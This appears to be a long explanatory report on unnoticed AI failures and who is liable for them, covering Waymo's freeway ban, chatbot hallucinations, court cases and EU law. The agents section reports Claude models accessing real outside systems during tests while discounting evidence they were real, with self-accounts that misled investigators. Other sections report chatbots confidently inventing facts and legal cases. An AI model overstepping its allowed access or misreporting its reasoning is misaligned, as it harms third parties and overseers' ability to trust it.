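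The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's next filing lists eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had updated its software again on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), so the last three entries came after two attempts at a fix. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates what appears to be the November 9 incident, near Burlingame on Route 101, to November 5, before the second attempt. The filing's date is more likely to be right, since the DMV also placed the incident in the following week.

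That same week a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the company's permits for public service and driverless testing. The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV noted that restrictions and corrections after the May incidents had not prevented new incidents. The public learned of the order on November 17.

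Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its taxis still run on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable. The evidence will come largely from Waymo, so the DMV depends on a company's account of its own cars, as it did with Cruise.

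On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. There was still no software fix for that problem by early December, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

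All the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, others may too. Five Waymo cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day in April, seven entered Bay Area closures on one day in May, and three entered the Burlingame closure in November. Seven human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. But shared software also lets Waymo correct or restrict every car within days.

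### Which conditions were unfamiliar

| Condition | How unfamiliar it was | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Person trapped under the car (Cruise) | Very | Pulled over instead of staying still |
| Police holding back freeway traffic | Fairly; such roadblocks are uncommon | Tried to pass |
| Officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | Partly; hand signals are routine, losing sight of the officer less so | Did not stay stopped |
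| Flooded road | Rare, but foreseeable | Slowed, then drove in |
| Closed freeway lanes | Each layout is new, but closures are routine | Entered and kept driving |
| Stopped school bus | Not at all | Drove past |

Engineers could have foreseen lane closures before the first freeway ride, because road crews close lanes every night. In Phoenix, the crews had planned the closures and put up signs. An arrangement of cones may still differ from every example in the training data, but that would explain the first few errors better than the last, because by November Waymo had known about the problem for seven months.

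The flood cases show that a driverless car must respond safely to a hazard as well as recognise it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) describes software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. If the car had already detected the water, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have helped little, because the fault was in how the car responded.

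The clearest case of a failure in familiar conditions involves school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children, which it signals with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. The company updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records no collisions from this fault. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

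A software recall can therefore be complete, with the update installed in every car, without having fixed the fault. Through its inquiry, NHTSA checks how the updated cars perform in traffic. The autumn incidents, which exposed construction workers to risk, showed that the June update had failed for closed lanes. Testing the update on closures that engineers had not used to develop it might have revealed the problem earlier, though no set of test closures could cover every layout.

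### What an average safety record can show

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers.

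An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The 68% figure is an average across four cities and does not show that Waymo had the higher crash rate in Austin, which Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports.

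Conditions that make up a small share of driving can be much more dangerous with little effect on the average. Suppose Waymo's cars drove one mile in 1,000, or about 271,000 miles, in some rare condition. At the human rate, they would have about one injury crash in those miles. If they were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, they would have about ten. Adding those crashes to the 185 would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%.

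The figures for the worst crashes depend on very few events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Two more serious Waymo crashes would make the reduction about 91%, which would still be very large. But three crashes are too few to show how the risk varies between rain, darkness and construction zones.

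In early 2026, Waymo described its human benchmark as one for surface streets, so the comparison may have little bearing on freeway driving. The data also end in June, before the incidents that led to the ban. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes would not affect the injury figure even if later data were included, because nobody crashed.

That absence of crashes is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each one had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of no collisions in all 11. The evidence is weaker still because the entries were not independent. Three cars that enter the same closure on the same night meet much the same workers and equipment.

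Waymo's supporters could argue that a ban sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. This is a strong argument against banning the taxis from city streets, where the 82% figure applies most directly, but the DMV did not do that. The argument is weaker for freeways, where the benchmark may not apply and Waymo had twice failed to fix a known fault. Construction workers also did not choose to take a taxi, and a lower risk for people elsewhere does not protect them from a car driving through their cones. It was therefore reasonable for the DMV to narrow the permit, because the taxis had a good average safety record but were dangerous around freeway construction.

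### Incidents that a crash report leaves out

The federal reporting order covers collisions, so a dangerous error that hurts nobody can go unreported. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that incidents like this, and cars blocking intersections, rarely appear in the data that companies must report.

Other people have supplied some of the missing information. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped. NHTSA says it later demanded information on every such incident the company knew of, including alleged ones. Another motorist filmed the car on Interstate 280.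 Since July 2026, a California law has let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

As with medical devices, someone has to notice an error before it can be reported. A school bus driver or highway patrol officer can witness an error involving their vehicle, but if a taxi's software mistakes a person in dark clothing for a shadow and the person happens to step back, there may be no witness. A recall filing can reveal such incidents without a crash, as Waymo's did, but only after the company has found them and decided they amount to a defect.

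Regulators could require companies to report every entry into a closed road, every obstruction of an emergency vehicle and every time remote staff rescue a car because its software misclassified a situation. They could also have outside reviewers check a random sample of apparently uneventful trips by comparing the recorded video with the software's classifications, much as doctors can review patients who triggered no sepsis alert. Companies would object to the cost and the loss of privacy for passengers and passers-by, and a small sample would miss the rarest errors. Sampling more heavily from new kinds of road, such as freeways in their first year of service, would focus the review on the conditions where average performance is the least useful guide.

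## Confident errors by chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot's mistake appears on one person's screen and usually reads just like the correct sentences around it, whereas a road worker or another driver may see a driverless taxi enter a closed lane. Airlines use chatbots to answer customers, Google puts AI-written summaries above its search results, and some lawyers use chatbots for legal research. Courts have had to decide who is responsible for false statements in all three settings.

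### Why a language model guesses

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Researchers call its plausible but false statements "hallucinations." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

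Each answer was in the right format. Dates appear throughout the training text, so a model learns well what a birthday looks like. But nothing about a person's name predicts the date, so the model can learn it only from text that states it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, compares this to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays. With enough photographs, a model can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from its picture. Readers therefore can't judge from good grammar and a precise date whether the model has the fact.

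Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower limit on these errors. They imagine a list of statements, half true and half false, and use the probabilities the model assigns to them to sort the true from the false. The model's error rate when it writes its own statements is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting.

error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will sort half of them wrongly. Nearly all the birthdays it writes will also be wrong, since a random guess is right one time in 365.

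A related result relies on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. Similarly, a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can expect to find many more. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

These results apply to a model after its first stage of training. They hold if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right, and if users ask the same kinds of question that the training text covers. A model can therefore hallucinate on an ordinary question if the answer is a fact that the training text seldom or never states. Kalai and colleagues treat questions that differ substantially from the training data as a further source of error.

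### How tests reward guessing

Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" when they train it further after the first stage, but most of the tests they use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a false statement.

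Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know," and takes away k points for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), a guess can never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct, p, is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence level of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

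OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the proposed penalties to those results.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −201 | −56 |

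On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Neither model was told of a penalty during the test, so the lower rows show how the ranking depends on the scoring, not how well either model could adapt to it.

This explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it spreads the blame across a whole field. It is a form of the "many hands" problem, since no single developer controls the tests that everyone uses. But OpenAI's own figures weaken the excuse. The company released a model that declined to answer half the questions, with accuracy two points lower, so a developer can reduce wrong answers without waiting for the tests to change.

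### Wrong answers in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Roughly one in eight of its definite answers is wrong. The October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, so its error rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

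Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate," the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this works out to about 57%, so when it lacks an answer it guesses more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model with a low rate rarely guesses, but it may also know very little.

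A more accurate model can also make more errors. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it attempted more of the questions it could not answer, and its wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of the total, so the net score stayed level. A company that chose its chatbot by accuracy alone would have missed the increase in wrong answers.

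Users can't reliably tell from an answer's wording whether it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, lower than the 0.63 of Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan.

The same study included questions with a missing detail, such as which person or place the user meant. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers included a stated assumption or mentioned the missing detail.

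### Air Canada's chatbot

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought the tickets at full price and applied six days later, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

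Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission," since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

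To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada's best argument was that he could have reached the correct policy with one click. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

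The decision does not show that the chatbot failed on an unfamiliar input. A question about bereavement fares is routine for an airline, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation happened almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older system repeating an outdated script. Air Canada could have found the error by asking the chatbot about the airline's published policies.

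The decision mentions only one record of the conversation, Moffatt's screenshot. A customer without one would have had to rely on Air Canada's logs, if it kept any. When the airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and assumed that any evidence the airline held would not have helped its case. Other courts could treat missing chatbot logs the same way, though this tribunal's decisions do not bind them.

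### Google's search summaries

Moffatt had used the chatbot directly, whereas the publishers who sued Google in Munich objected to what its search engine showed other people about them. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, had falsely associated the publishers with subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a regional court granted an interim injunction on May 28, 2026, and held Google directly liable for the false statements.

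The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking them. That argument is weaker here than it was for Air Canada, because the readers who could have checked the summaries were not the ones harmed. A reader who believed the summary would have avoided the publishers, who would never have known about the lost sale.

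The error may have involved an unfamiliar input. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with other companies. A system is more likely to mix up small firms than famous ones, because less text exists about small firms. But the court's finding does not establish why the system confused these companies.

The publishers harmed by the mistake sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, but Google did not correct the text, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Once Google had received the letter, ignorance was no longer an excuse, whatever had caused the original mistake.

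Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted by the magazine Security Management, it said that "the overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that the ruling is "not yet final." That may well be true of AI Overviews in general, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy in searches for two Munich publishers. A better objection to the ruling is that no company can check every summary before it appears, so strict liability might lead Google to stop producing summaries about little-known firms. Those firms may be better off with an ordinary list of links than with a confident summary about the wrong company.

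### Lawyers and invented cases

When lawyers have filed invented citations, judges have punished the lawyers and not the companies whose chatbots generated them. The best-known American case is Mata v. Avianca (2023). Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting Mata's case. It generated several fake ones, with courts, dates and quotations, and when Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, it answered yes. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking it.

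Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them.

Of the three examples, this is the clearest case of a model working beyond what its training covered. The dispute was over whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for injury claims under an international treaty, and few real decisions address that question. But legal citations follow a strict format that is common in written text, so ChatGPT could easily produce something that looked like a precedent, just as DeepSeek-V3 could with a birthday.

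In a later case, Lacey v. State Farm (2025), such errors passed through two law firms and reached the court. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other, who put its citations into a brief without checking them. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling the dispute for the court, found the argument persuasive until he looked up the decisions and discovered that some did not exist. If he had not checked, the invented cases might have affected his ruling. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

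### Who had to check

Responsibility in these cases depended on who made the statement to the person it harmed, and what that person could fairly expect. This is why Air Canada and Google could not pass the duty to check on to users, while the lawyers, as users themselves, could not defend themselves by saying they had relied on a chatbot. Air Canada told Moffatt something false about its own fares, and Google published a false claim about the publishers. Schwartz and LoDuca put invented cases before a judge and an opponent who were entitled to assume that a lawyer had read them.

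Lawyers also have the training and time to check. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and makes a missing case obvious. A nurse has no equivalent way to test a low sepsis score, and McGee's Tesla gave him under two seconds. These lawyers had more control over the filing than anyone else, so the idea of a moral crumple zone fits them poorly.

Punishing the lawyer does not hold the developer accountable. A model that invents a case and then confirms it is real misleads the lawyer, even if the lawyer should have known better. OpenAI had far more information than Schwartz about how often its model made things up. A court deciding whether to punish a lawyer has no reason to examine how the developer trained the model, just as the criminal case against Vasquez could not correct Uber's decisions. Errors that neither clients nor their lawyers noticed also harm the clients, at least through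 legal fees and delay.

### Agents that misread a test

In all these cases, a person read the text before acting on it. An AI agent, which carries out a task of many steps by itself, can act on its own mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests.

An outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the test environment was connected. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so the situation was unfamiliar in at least that respect. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner and said that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

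The September report withdrew part of that explanation. Anthropic had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and it now concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. The unfamiliar situation therefore explains only part of what happened, and an investigator who accepted a model's account of its own reasoning would have missed the rest.

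Anthropic notified the affected parties, published the record of the most serious incident and agreed to give the independent evaluator METR wide access for its own investigation. Anthropic had found the fourth incident only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to be involved, and they depended on Anthropic's logs to learn what had happened.

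### What insurers cover

A company that must pay for its chatbot's errors may hope its insurer will cover the cost. General liability policies often don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether the policies cover such errors. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Insurers can exclude generative AI claims broadly, or exclude only those for "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation and therefore complaints like the Munich publishers'. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, for any use of AI, to add to policies for company directors and professional errors. Lawyers' malpractice policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, whatever the cause.

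Other insurers sell specialist cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay legal costs and damages if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

An insurance trigger based on average accuracy can miss an error like Air Canada's. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, 95% correctly, and 100 of the questions are about bereavement fares. If it starts getting all of those wrong, its overall accuracy falls only to about 94%, but over a year it misleads 1,200 customers. If one in ten loses C$650, the total is C$78,000, but no single loss is likely to exceed the deductible, the part of each claim that the company must pay itself. The insurer may therefore pay nothing unless the policy treats the 120 losses as one claim.

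Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. An error that takes three years to surface will therefore fall under a later policy, which may by then exclude claims involving AI.

Insurers also worry that one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. They could reduce that risk, and the risk of slow losses, by requiring companies to check a random sample of answers against their own written policies. If the airline in the example checked 300 answers a month, it would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one about bereavement fares in the first month.

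## European law on AI duties and product liability

The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada applied an ordinary rule about careless statements, but the European Union has two laws that deal with AI or software directly. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who develop and deploy risky systems. The revised Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, including software. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, but most of the AI Act's duties for medical AI will not apply until August 2028.

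### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. A program that looks for tumours in scans would normally be high-risk, while an airline's customer service chatbot would not. Aircraft remain under aviation law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

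The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

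Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A developer that sells one copy of a scan-reading tool in July 2028 can therefore keep selling that design to new hospitals without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and this deadline may apply to tools made for public hospitals.

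The exemption gives developers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even if hospitals' patients or equipment have changed since training. But competition and medical device law give them reasons to update it.

The duties may also be lighter for medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission, the EU's executive, must specify which duties it will limit because other product laws already give equal protection.

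### What developers and deployers must do

The Commission publishes the Act's current text online, article by article. These are the duties that bear most on silent failure:

| Duty | Developer (the Act's "provider") | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions (Articles 13 and 26) | State the system's accuracy, its limits and foreseeable conditions that could affect it | Follow the instructions |
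| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the training, authority and support to do so |
| Accuracy and robustness (Articles 15 and 26) | Keep performance at an appropriate level throughout the system's life | Ensure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose |
| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Follow a monitoring plan after sale | Monitor the system in use; suspend it and notify others if it may present a risk |
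| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Report them to the authorities and investigate | Tell the developer immediately, then the authorities |

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A developer might therefore leave out the model of scanner used, which an investigator would need to detect a change of equipment.

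Article 13 makes some of the contents of a voluntary model card compulsory. Developers must disclose "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. "Foreseeable" covers more than the faults a developer has already found. Developers of scan-reading software know that hospitals replace scanners, so their instructions should address that possibility even if they have not measured its effect. But developers have to specify the input data and report results for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate," and they need not mark missing results as "not tested."

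The oversight rules suit visible failures better than silent ones. Under Article 14, the people supervising a system must be able to detect anomalies and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A radiologist who knows this still can't tell which of 100 confident "clear" results is wrong. Deployers may also struggle to show that their oversight is real. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies often point to an organisational chart, but they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

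Article 15 comes closest to addressing distribution shift. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. An unfamiliar scanner could count as such an inconsistency. However, the article sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify how much performance may vary and still count as consistent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these robustness rules.

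*Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use." If the instructions tell a hospital to have doctors re-read 50 randomly chosen "clear" scans each quarter, the hospital is legally required to do it. But if they only advise staff to watch for unusual results, the hospital can comply without looking for missed tumours. The Commission must publish guidance on developers' monitoring plans by September 2027, including a template, which would be a good place to recommend random checks.

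### Reports of serious incidents

The duty to report begins only after serious harm. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) confirms that the Act does not require reports of ordinary "incidents," so a near miss would go unreported. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the developer about a serious incident. It adds that for medical devices, the Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights.

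Developers report other harm to patients under the EU's medical device law instead. An incident under that law includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device." The definition is wide enough to cover a gradual loss of accuracy, but someone has to measure the loss before it can be reported.

When the Act's reporting rules do apply, they protect the evidence. The developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Otherwise, an update could replace the version that failed. *Article 73* requires the authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

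The reporting article formally took effect in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), and the amendment did not postpone it. The article probably changes little in practice yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until 2027 and 2028, and most systems sold before then will be exempt.

### When software is a defective product

Authorities enforce the AI Act, but they don't compensate patients. An injured person can seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

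A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or claims by companies for their own losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt recover his fare or the Munich publishers recover lost business.

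A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. For scan-reading software, those other products include the scanner. A product does not become defective merely because its manufacturer later releases a better one.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers remain responsible for software while they control it, and they keep control as long as they can supply updates. They can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one that safety requires. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, describe liability frameworks for models that drift or change without notice as immature, a gap the directive partly fills.

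The hospital is not usually liable under the directive, because it did not make the product. But a hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts the result into service.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

Manufacturers usually know much more about their products than the people injured by them, which Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes as a long-standing obstacle to claims. The directive lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient faced with thousands of lines of software logs.

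The court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An obvious malfunction is almost the opposite of a silent failure. The safety rule presumption could be more useful, but the AI Act's delay weakens it. A patient cannot rely on a medical tool's breach of Article 13 or 15 of the Act until August 2028, and the exemption for older designs will prolong this gap. The patient could still rely on a breach of medical device law.

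The directive also helps claimants when the technology is so complex that proving the defect, or that it caused the harm, would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes the defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. Supporters of this defence argue that companies would abandon useful products if they had to pay for harm from dangers that no test could reveal. Opponents reply that uncompensated patients bear the losses themselves.

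The defence should seldom succeed when a change of scanner causes the failure, because researchers have known for years that models can fail on unfamiliar equipment, and a developer can test for it. The defence is stronger for a new disease that changes how a tumour looks, at least until doctors have enough cases for a test.

### National laws and the withdrawn proposal

EU countries must put the new directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Four days before the deadline, it is unclear how many of the 27 will be ready. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, they would depend on judges interpreting existing law in line with it. The 1985 directive will still govern products placed on the market before December 9.

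Countries generally may not make the rules stricter or looser. But if they notify the Commission by the same deadline, they can keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the state-of-knowledge defence. They can also remove the defence for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

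Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive were enough, and that a third law would add costs before anyone had seen how those two worked. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed withdrawing it. Critics of the withdrawal warned that victims and companies would face different fault rules in each country.

Claims against deployers are now harder than claims against manufacturers, as the critics say. But the proposal would have done less for patients than its name suggests. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. The proposal's preamble also excluded harm from a human decision in which AI had only given advice, so it might not have covered a scan that a radiologist also read.

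### A hospital changes its scanner

Suppose a developer first sells a scan-reading tool in September 2028, after the AI Act's duties for medical devices have begun. A hospital starts using it in January 2029 and replaces its scanner in June. The tool's instructions do not mention scanner models, and nobody tests the tool on images from the new scanner. In September the tool marks a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees. In March 2031 another scan shows advanced cancer, and a specialist finds a small tumour in the 2029 image.

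The developer should have foreseen a change of scanner and covered it in the instructions. Medical image files normally name the scanner that produced them, so the developer could also have added a simple check to refuse or flag images from untested scanner models.

The hospital had its own duty to ensure its images suited the tool. It chose the scanner, and it could have tested the tool on new scans with known results before relying on it. The developer's silence about scanners partly excuses the hospital, which could reasonably have expected a warning. The Act places no separate duty on the radiologist, whose conduct a court would judge under national medical law.

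The patient may not know that the hospital used AI. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This duty covers only the uses listed in the Act, which normally do not include medical devices that read scans. The patient might learn about the tool only by requesting the hospital's records.

| Record | Likely holder | What it could settle |
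|---|---|---|
| Original image file | Hospital | Whether the tumour was visible, and which scanner made the image |
| Log of the tool's version and output | Hospital or developer | Whether the tool marked the scan as clear |
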